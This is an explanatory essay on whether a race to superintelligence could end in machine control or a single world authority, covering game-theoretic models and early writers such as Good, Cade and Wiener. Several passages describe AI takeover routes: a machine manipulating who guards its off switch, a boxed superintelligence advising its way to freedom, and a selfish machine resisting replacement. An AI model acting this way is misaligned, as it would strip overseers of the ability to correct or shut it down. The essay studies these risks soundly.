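# Could a race to build superintelligence end in machine control or a single world authority?

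## What do these arguments claim?

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all intellectual tasks. Since the 1960s, writers have argued that states or firms competing to build it could unintentionally put machines in control of the important decisions, or one authority in charge of the whole world. As of late 2026, experts do not generally consider any AI system superintelligent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that superintelligence "remains only a theoretical possibility".

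In 2024, according to Rendall and colleagues, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI, and Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far beyond us as we are beyond frogs or fieldmice. The boundary between the two is loose. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that no agreed definition exists and use one limited to economically relevant work.

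### The steps

Authors differ on the details, but the core of the argument is short:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Whoever owns the first one could dominate everybody else.
3. The rivals know this.
4. Each therefore hurries, for fear that another will get there first.

From there the path forks:

- The owner can get the full use of the machine only by letting it decide. That way lies machine control.
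- The owner can stop anyone else from building one. That way lies a single authority.

In this argument, a *race* is competition in which each side speeds up because it fears that another will build superintelligence first. Ordinary rivalry over technology does not qualify. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States could pursue a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence.

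The arguments depend mostly on the claim that the first owner of superintelligence could dominate the world. Writers call a lead large enough to make this possible a *decisive strategic advantage*, or sometimes a "decisive military advantage". The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds two qualifications. The advantage is relative to its time, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, since a state that could wreck the world with nuclear weapons could not necessarily rule it.

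Katzke and Futerman find the clearest statement of the claim in the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts of superintelligence that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". They argue that this prediction depends on two conditions. First, military ability must increase abruptly, because a gradual increase would let rivals build their own systems and keep up, or see what is coming and interfere while they still can. Second, superintelligence must defeat nuclear deterrence, because nobody can dominate a state that can still credibly threaten retaliation.

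The usual reason for expecting a jump is the *intelligence explosion*, rapid growth in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines. Rendall and colleagues describe a repeating loop in which AI systems help engineer AI systems that are better at the same work. They say this could improve chips and chip production as well as software. They also accept that superintelligence could develop gradually, giving societies time to adapt. So someone can accept that people will build superintelligence and still doubt that its first owner would dominate.

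The step about knowledge depends on two assumptions, which Katzke and Futerman spell out. The first is that states are well informed about what superintelligence could do. The second is that they respond more or less rationally, putting their own survival ahead of expansion (scholars of international relations call this view defensive realism). If either assumption is false, states may have no motive to race. For example, a government has no reason to hurry if it dismisses superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to do.

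For a race to start, each side only has to believe that superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage, or suspect that its rival believes this. The race could do harm even if no such advantage exists. A single world authority requires more, because one side would need a real advantage to rule the world.

### Why knowing leads to hurrying

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of why a government might not slow down even if it sees the danger. The models lead to very different advice. In both, two sides choose at the same time whether to restrain themselves or race. A payoff of 4 is a side's best result and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is side A's payoff.

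In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 for restraining and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for restraining and 2 for racing. A gains a point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game defined only by the order of its four payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), its discovery is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950.

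A familiar defence of racing has this structure. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the popular argument that if we don't build superintelligence, a rival company or China will, and that would be worse.

In a *trust dilemma*, each side prefers joint restraint to any other outcome and races only if it expects the other to race. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or each settle for catching a hare alone.

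| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only two payoffs have swapped, so joint restraint earns 4 and racing alone earns 3. A now does best by restraining if B restrains, but still does best by racing if B races. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own move alone, and both sides prefer joint restraint.

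What A should do depends on how likely B is to restrain. Call that probability p, and treat the payoffs as amounts rather than mere rankings. Then A can expect, on average:

- from restraint, 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p;
- from racing, 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

The two are equal when p is one half, so restraint does better than racing if B is more than 50% likely to restrain itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2p for restraint and 2 + 2p for racing, so racing is one point better however likely B is to restrain itself.

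The 50% figure depends on these numbers. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their own trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table lists the two one-sided outcomes in the reverse of the usual order, but the definition in their text makes clear which is which.) With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice once the other side is about 11% likely to restrain. They conclude that when a race is dangerous enough, even inspections that are far from perfect can support an agreement.

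The threshold can also rise. If restraining alone in the table's trust dilemma meant permanent subjugation, worth −8 instead of 1, A would need to be about 91% sure that B would restrain itself before doing the same. A side that considers only its worst case will race in any trust dilemma, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this rule makes more sense in contests where one player's gain is the other's loss.

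In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model for RAND in which two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated path to AGI. Both suffer if either accelerates and a riskier machine results. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when the extra reward a country expects from accelerating alone exceeds this shared harm. When the harm is larger, the race becomes what they call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues add lopsided cases, in which a leader has good reason to pause while a laggard has good reason to keep racing.

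Seeing two powers race would not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because a joint race is a stable outcome of both games. If one power believed its rival's promise to hold back, it would have enough reason to stop in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would have an opportunity to win by continuing to race.

### Letting the machine decide, and stopping everyone else

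If someone builds superintelligence first, one possible result is *machine control*, where machines make the important decisions and people cannot in practice overrule them. This can happen through *delegation*, when people choose to hand decisions to machines, or through *loss of control*, when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it.

Machines could also gain control through delegation, without any malfunction. Katzke and Futerman point out that nuclear weapons require people in the loop, whereas a superintelligence could act on its own, and that this autonomy is a key part of its military potential. An owner who insisted on approving every move would limit the system to the speed of its human staff and lose much of the advantage it had raced to gain, so owners would face steady pressure to approve less. A commander who lets a system choose targets remains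 in charge if they can take that decision back the next day, but has no practical power to overrule the system if doing so would mean losing the war.

The other possible outcome is a *singleton*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The owner of the first superintelligence might become that agency by using its lead to keep others from catching up.

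A singleton is a broader idea than a world government. It could contain many different people and groups pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A world government that ruled the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach.

### Four end states

Put the two branches together and at least four different worlds could come out of them.

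| End state | Machine control? | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine rules openly | Yes | Yes, if no rival can resist it |
| People hold office but a machine decides | Yes | Only if one machine stands above every government |
| A small human group rules through a machine | No, while the group can still overrule it | Yes, if the group's reach is worldwide |
| States create an authority by agreement | No, unless the authority hands over its decisions | Yes, if it can enforce its will on everyone |

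The same outcome can be both machine control and a single world authority. Bostrom counts a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine as a possible singleton, alongside a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. Rendall and colleagues make the same connection in terms from international relations, where "anarchy" means that no authority stands above states. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, but that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch".

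Machine control can also arise without a singleton. For example, two hostile blocs could each be run in practice by its own machine, even if neither had beaten the other.

Machine control would be hardest to recognise if people stayed in office. Bostrom imagines a machine singleton that is virtually undetectable in daily life because it only enforces a few background conditions, such as general security. Parliaments could go on sitting in such a world, lacking only the power to change those conditions.

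Rule by a small group is a danger at home as well as abroad. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled an American superintelligence, whether one company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, making a successful coup far more likely. If those rulers came to depend on a machine they could no longer overrule, the machine would be in control even though they still held office, and their subjects might not notice the change.

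An authority created by agreement could have the same worldwide power as one created by conquest, though it might answer to different people. None of these definitions implies that the result would be a disaster, and Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He worries that if one goes bad, no outside society will remain to overtake it, take in its refugees or set it a better example.

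### "Could" and "will"

An argument that a race *could* end in one of these states needs each step to be possible, while an argument that it *will* needs each step to be true, so uncertainty accumulates. Someone who gave each of the four numbered steps an 80% chance, granting the ones before it, would give all four together about a 41% chance, without yet accounting for the fork.

The careful authors mostly claim only that a race could end in one of these ways. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that states are rational. They don't argue for either assumption, because they aim to show that people who believe both should fear the race. Rendall and colleagues say that none of their scenarios of misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) is a foregone conclusion. Roussel and colleagues note that no one is certain superintelligence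 is even possible.

Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He offers this as an opinion on an open question, and the claim covers every route over any length of time, including slow political integration without a race.

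## What did writers of the 1960s say would happen?

In 1966 C. Maxwell Cade set out the race argument in nearly its modern form. He expected states to realise that superhuman machines were possible, fear any rival that had one, and end up under a single world authority.

Earlier writers had already described most of these ideas. The fear of machine rule is much older than the fear of a race. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic risk from AI, starts with Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Alan Turing concluded in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In both passages, machines improve until they are in charge, and rival states play no part.

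### A machine for governing

On 28 December 1948 *Le Monde* printed an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar interested in logic, about a possible machine for governing (*machine à gouverner*). He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had just announced a science of control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle had few examples to draw on. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly any real computers existed at the time, and France had none.

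*Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to modern technology, reprints Dubarle's whole article. Dubarle began with what machines could already do. One could compute a shell's path in thirty seconds, a calculation that would take a skilled person at least two days. Others directed anti-aircraft guns by predicting where a pilot would be a moment later, even though the pilot knew someone was shooting at him. Dubarle thought that if a machine could predict one person trying to get away, then with enough data it might predict markets and public opinion, and work out what a government should do about them.

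He then drew on game theory, which was new, and compared governing to a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player on every front and the only one coordinating all the others. It could offer everyone else a choice between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan, without needing violence.

Dubarle imagined this either in a world of many states or under a *gouvernement unique*, a single government of the planet, which seemed to him much simpler. The English version that Wiener later printed has "a human government of this planet", which leaves out the idea of a single government. Dubarle feared "a great World State" where deliberate injustice might be the only way to keep the masses statistically happy.

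Dubarle also saw the main weakness in his own idea. People react to what a government does, so the rules of the game change while the machine is still calculating. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election. He thought the predictions could be stable only if most people were too unaware to react or willingly left the decisions to a few privileged players.

Dubarle described an overwhelming advantage and a possible world state, but not a race to build the machine. He did not say which state would get it first, or what the others would do in the meantime. He soon lost much of his alarm. Triclot reports that by September 1950 Dubarle was telling readers of the journal *Esprit* that the resources for scientific government had barely begun to exist, and that there was time to think about it.

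Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* in the 1950s, but disagreed about where the danger lay. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The real danger, he thought, was that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use such machines to control everybody else. He added that both sides in the Cold War already had a sort of governing machine: groups of officials who made policy by mechanical rules, many of them taken from game theory.

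By 1960 Wiener was more worried about the machines themselves. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he pointed to draughts programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who wrote them. His larger concern was speed. People might be able to understand everything a machine did, but too late, so that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". This could happen with a machine that was faster than people but no cleverer.

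Wiener applied this to nuclear war. He thought it quite possible that states would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the games did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

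This delegation turns into machine control if people cannot tell in time that they should take the decision back. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener attributed the danger essentially to "intellectual laziness", which people could correct. His 1960 example is less comforting, because two sides that each fear a sudden attack have a reason to automate their response however alert they are.

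### Good's two oracles

The British mathematician I. J. Good was much more cheerful. His *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) moves from discussing a mechanical lizard to discussing world government in about two pages.

He thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would then cost many times as much, but one like the baby Newton would cost only slightly more than one like an ordinary baby. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow.

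Good thought the machines would also have to give political and economic advice, because they would eliminate disease, causing overpopulation, and design efficient robots, causing unemployment. He joked that the advice should be sensible and come in impressive, status-acquiring boxes.

Good observed that machines can exchange information much faster than the members of a human committee can talk. If the links between them are tight enough, whether there is one machine or several becomes a matter of definition. He wanted there eventually to be only one of these "oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. But he did not think conflict was inevitable. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to join together. He called this "a possible route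 to world government".

Good moved from one of these two very different proposals to the other in a few lines, without remarking on the difference. In the first, states agree to put one machine under an international body, and people remain in charge. In the second, the machines decide to merge, and governments find out afterwards. Both would produce what Bostrom later called a singleton, but only in the second would machines already be making the most important decision.

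The merger needs several things to go right:

- The two governments must let their most valuable machines talk to each other freely.
- Neither government can cut the connection when it sees what is happening.
- The machines must care more about avoiding conflict than about the aims of the countries that built them.

Good gave no reason for that last assumption, and another remark in the same essay counts against it. He worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. A machine that selfish might also refuse to merge with a Russian one.

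The essay is more a loose speculation than a worked-out forecast. Good followed the merger with the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!" and guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. If there was a ceiling, machines would still retrieve information, translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but by the standards of gifted people most of the music and poetry would be uninspired.

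I. J. Good's best-known paper is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). "Ultraintelligent machine" was his term for a superintelligence, and he used the phrase "intelligence explosion" in this paper. He had already described the mechanism in 1959, when he added that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. James Barrat observed in Gizmodo that people who quote the paper almost always leave out its opening sentence.

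If survival depends on building the machine early, as Good writes in his opening sentence, then delay is dangerous. But if safety depends on the machine being docile, as he writes in his proviso, then hurrying is dangerous too, unless intelligence itself makes a machine docile. The need to build early is a reason to hurry even without a rival. On Good's view, if every country agreed to slow down, they would still be risking everyone's survival.

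### Cade's argument, step by step

Cade supplied the rivals. His argument, in the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, goes like this:

1. Political leaders slowly realise that a nation could build a machine with superhuman thinking ability, if it made a major national effort.
2. A nation that made the effort would want to use the machine to its full capacity, which means letting it make major decisions of national policy.
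3. The nation would then face a dilemma. If it restricted the machine's data, the decisions would be worse. If it did not, it would virtually have surrendered control to "the judgment of the robot".
4. Any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence would quickly rise to world domination.
5. This prospect guarantees that somebody will build the machine sooner or later. If the West does not, a country more used to "iron dictatorships" will.
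6. Each major nation must therefore hand control to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that have already done so.
7. The process ends with the whole Earth under "a single supreme central authority".

It is a good argument, in the sense that a reader can see where to attack it.

The second step depends on governments using whatever they have paid for. They often do, but a government can also spend a fortune on a weapon in the hope of never using it. The existing ministers would also have to approve the mechanical ministers, so Cade needs a pressure strong enough to make politicians give up their jobs. Cade introduces that pressure, the fear of domination, only at step 4, so step 2 is weak until a rival appears.

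The dilemma about data leaves out an obvious third option, in which a government gives the machine everything it knows, asks for advice, and keeps the decision. Cade's objection to this rests entirely on the word "virtually". If ministers cannot check the machine's reasoning, and they do worse each time they overrule it, they may end up signing whatever it recommends. That is plausible, but Cade did not establish the two assumptions it requires, that people cannot evaluate the advice in the time they have and that the advice is reliably better than their own judgment. Wiener's point about speed supports the first assumption in wartime, but much less so for a pension reform.

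Even where the dilemma is real, its severity depends on how much withholding data worsens the machine's advice. If withholding the most dangerous tenth of the data made the advice 1% worse, a nation could easily accept the restriction, but it could not if the advice became useless. Cade treated the loss as though it were always too great to accept.

The fourth step is the decisive strategic advantage, which Cade asserted without an argument. He assumed that poor decisions are what hold nations back, which is only sometimes true. A small country with excellent advice is still small, and a large one still needs steel, soldiers, and time to carry out a good plan. Cade avoided the problem of small countries by limiting his claim to "any major nation". But the claim still requires the machine to be good at something that quickly produces power, such as inventing weapons, and he wrote only that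 the machine leads.

The word "quickly" then creates a problem two steps later. The other nations have no choice to make if the first machine-led nation rises too fast for anyone to respond, so step 6 never happens. But if it rises slowly enough for the others to install their own mechanical ministers, it is much less clear that any nation will dominate the others.

Step 5 depends on governments believing in the prospect, and Cade only asserts that leaders will come to realise what is possible. He also assumes that no agreement can prevent the effort. The phrase "sooner or later" makes his prediction safer but less useful, because no amount of waiting could refute it.

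His remark about dictatorships raises the question of whether the dictator himself would obey the machine. People who are used to obeying a dictator might well accept orders from a machine, but the dictator might not, because he has more personal power to lose than any elected minister. To accept its orders, he would have to believe either that the machine would keep serving him or that a foreign machine was about to destroy him. So a dictatorship might build the machine early but be slow to obey it.

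### The missing cell

Cade's sixth step has the same structure as the two-player games in the previous section. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to keep their human ministers or hand over to a machine.

| | B keeps its ministers | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its ministers** | Both govern themselves | B dominates A |
| **A hands over** | A dominates B | Two machine-led powers, and then somehow one authority |

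Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how much a government wants to dominate the world if it has to give up governing to do so, which Cade did not discuss. Leaders who would rather win through a machine than keep governing are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the others are in a trust dilemma. One country that would rather win is enough to frighten all the others, and in Cade's argument the "iron dictatorships" are the countries to fear.

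The claim that a nation should prefer its own mechanical ministers to foreign ones also assumes that the domestic machine will remain loyal to the nation that built it. If the machine pursues aims of its own, citizens have little reason to care which laboratory it came from. Cade's argument therefore requires a machine independent enough for the handover to count as a surrender, but loyal enough for the surrender to be worth making. Such a machine is possible, just as a regent can rule in a child's interest, but it would be hard to build, and a nation in a hurry would have to get it right the first time.

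The seventh step should follow from the bottom right cell, but nothing in the passage fills that cell. If America and Russia both installed mechanical ministers, one might defeat the other, or they might deter each other indefinitely, leaving two machine-run blocs and no single authority.

Good's essay had suggested a way to fill the gap four years earlier. If the two machines concluded that conflict was wasteful and joined together, a single authority would follow without a war. Good's most hopeful idea, if true, would therefore complete Cade's most frightening inference. They disagreed less about the possible outcome than about how it would come about and whether to welcome it. Good saw a single machine as the cure for conflict, whereas Cade thought a single authority would result from it.

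Good and Cade also disagreed, in effect, about the United Nations. Good wanted the UN to control the only oracle but did not explain how the UN would get it. If Cade was right that the machine brings world domination, the country that owned it would be giving the UN the means to dominate the world. A country might do that if it feared its own machine, though Cade's nations fear only each other, or if it expected a rival to catch up soon.

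Muehlhauser puts Cade in the same entry as *Colossus*, a novel by Dennis Feltham Jones also published in 1966, in which the two superpowers' rivalry in computers ends with machine rule over the planet. The novel describes a takeover, but in Cade's version no machine has to rebel or malfunction. Each government understands the danger and still chooses to hand over control, because it fears its neighbours more than the machine.

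### What later writers kept

Other writers of the time shared Cade's confidence that thinking machines were possible. In *Intelligence in the Universe*, MacGowan and Ordway wrote that a general-purpose digital computer "can think in every sense of the word", provided somebody gave an explicit definition of thinking. Arthur C. Clarke quoted them in *The Mind of the Machine* (Playboy, 1968) and remarked that the proviso was the catch, since there must be almost as many definitions of thinking as there are thinkers.

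Clarke passed on Good's ideas to a large audience, including the claim that the survival of civilisation might depend on an ultraintelligent machine. When he quoted Good's line about the last invention, he left out the condition that the machine be docile. He imagined a small human population living beside a culture of ultraintelligent machines, with no areas of conflict between them. His future has no competing governments that might involve the machines in anyone's affairs, and he does not explain their absence.

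The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had wondered whether people could keep some control of superior machines, "assuming that we would want to", a phrase Clarke called ominous. Cade's ministers do want to keep control, but give it up because they think the alternative is worse.

In 1970 Good described how a machine that advised people could come to rule them, which Cade's third step had not explained. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good replied that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, recommend that they be well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Each recommendation might look reasonable to the people who accepted it, but in the end nobody would be left to turn off the power. Good concluded that people had to monitor the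 machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

The mechanism still depends on people accepting a long series of recommendations about who guards the switch. One firm rule that the machine has no say in appointing its operators would block this particular route. Good's story is more convincing as an illustration of how many such rules a government would need.

In Muehlhauser's timeline, the entries after 1966 are mostly about whether people could control a superintelligence, and rivalry between states no longer appears. The timeline is incomplete and records only new ideas, so it does not show that writers had stopped discussing rivalry. In 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz expressed both sides of Good's thinking, writing that human survival might depend on building the machine early, or that the machine might make humanity redundant.

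The roboticist Hans Moravec also argued from competition, but with different opponents in mind. In 1988 he accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, and that even machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competitive situations. He nevertheless defended rushing towards them because "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". That culture could face a deadly virus, an asteroid, the expansion of the Sun, invaders from the stars or a black hole, and he thought a larger and more competent culture would deal better with all of them.

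This race is harder to call off than Cade's, because two governments can agree to slow down, but no agreement can stop an asteroid. It is also much slower, at least for most of the items on the list. The Sun will not expand for billions of years, so it gives no reason to build a dangerous machine this century instead of a safer one in the next. Only the virus comes close to justifying a rush, and people might deal with that without building their successors.

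In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced Good's intelligence explosion to new readers in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He also argued against the last safe option in Cade's dilemma. Cade had assumed that a government could keep control of the machine by restricting its data, but would get worse decisions as a result. Vinge thought that confining a superintelligence was "intrinsically impractical". In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom.

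The comparison assumes the masters act on the advice. If they refused to listen, they would have no use for the prisoner, and a rival who listened to its own machine would have the advantage Cade described. If Vinge was right, Cade's cautious government would make worse decisions and still lose control.

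## Why would rivals who know the danger still cut safety?

Cade did not say how much safety his frightened governments would give up, or what might make them give up less. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman answered both questions for a simple hypothetical race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a version of which appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. Later modellers have changed its assumptions to see which results still hold.

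Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Luck determines each team's capability, c, which ranges from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team chooses its safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly, so a team that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

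Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

Nobody in this model is ignorant of the danger. Every team knows exactly what each cut in safety does to the odds.

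### A lead of 0.2

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can do one of two things:

- It can hold back and let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it.
- It can undercut the leader. To make up the gap, its own safety must fall just below s − Δ. That is also its chance of success, so winning this way is worth just under s − Δ.

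The rival holds back if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. If enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

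At enmity 0.5, the leader can't choose a safety level of 0.5, because the rival would then gain more by undercutting (almost 0.3) than by holding back (0.25). At a safety level of 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the rival, so it has no reason to undercut.

Both teams do badly out of this. At enmity 0.5, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the rival 0.2. If both had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won, and their payoffs would have been 1 and 0.5. But if the leader took full precautions, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.8, raising its expected payoff from 0.5 to just under 0.8. The temptation to cut safety is the same as in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both teams understand the risk perfectly.

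The useful result is that doubling the lead does as much good as halving the enmity, because the outcome depends on the ratio between them. The 80% isn't a forecast, since nobody can measure a real laboratory's lead or enmity in these units.

Of the two, enmity is easier to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology, and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to their model a commitment by the winner to share its extraordinary profits. Suppose, at enmity 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, that the winner gives the loser a tenth of its prize. Success is then worth 0.9 to the winner and 0.6 to the loser, so the rival holds back as long as 0.6s is at least 0.9(s − 0.2), where s is the leader's safety level. The leader can raise its safety to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%. But this works only if the loser believes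 the promise beforehand, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break it without fear of punishment.

### More teams, more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over every possible combination of team capabilities. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's.

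In the case of complete ignorance, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But with n equal teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its victory is now ε more likely to end in disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, while a larger µ, which means that talent counts for more and corner-cutting for less, increases it.

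These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give when µ is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing where they stand makes teams in this race more likely to cut safety, because they can see when taking a risk would help them win. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to consider every rival it might face, and a small cut in safety wouldn't change the result against most of them. A team that learns it is weak knows it will probably lose if it is careful. Two teams that learn they are evenly matched know that the slightest cut will decide the race, so each keeps undercutting the other until there is hardly any safety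 left.

According to the paper's abstract, danger rises as teams know more, but the body of the paper includes exceptions. When talent matters little (low µ) and enmity (e) is low, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is about 78% if each team knows only its own capability and about 67% if they know both. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and talent matters a lot, because only weak teams cut safety and the strongest of many teams is rarely weak.

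*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors leads to less safety, but through a different mechanism. Firms in its model divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and speed only improves a firm's chance of being first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and a smaller share to safety. Past a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative.

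Dziuda's explanation, in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. A firm that drops out gives up the prize and removes only its own contribution to the danger.

Two other results matter for policy. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but in a small market it can also make the outcome safer, since firms can put more into both speed and safety. A firm that convincingly commits to going slower can also lead its competitors to slow down. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a leader who promised more safety than Δ/e would lose to a less careful rival, because the higher score always wins and a rival gains nothing by staying slightly behind.

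Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examined this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They modeled races that differ in decisiveness, meaning how sharply a small lead in performance raises a state's probability of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that when everyone's capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close slash safety to win. On balance, races with public information are less risky than races in which each state knows only its own capability, except when decisiveness is high.

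So the 2013 warning about information applies mainly to races where a tiny lead wins everything. Whether a race to superintelligence would be like that depends on whether the first owner could dominate everyone else. People who believe most strongly that this would happen have the most reason to worry about what rivals learn about each other.

### The laggard who might still win

The race in the 2013 model ends after one move, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states compete over many periods. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version of the technology it can build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. A state that reaches full mastery can't cause a disaster, which gives states a reason to wait. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's by e, which is always less than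 1.

In the 2013 model with open information, a closer race is always more dangerous, but here the effect depends on the laggard. A laggard that has little chance of winning, or doesn't much mind losing, waits until it catches up before taking the risk. One that is desperate to win and has fairly effective, though inferior, technology takes the risk while still behind. The leader may then hurry too, to finish the race before its rival causes a disaster that hurts them both. In that case, the race becomes safer once the laggard catches up, because the laggard can then get the same performance at less risk.

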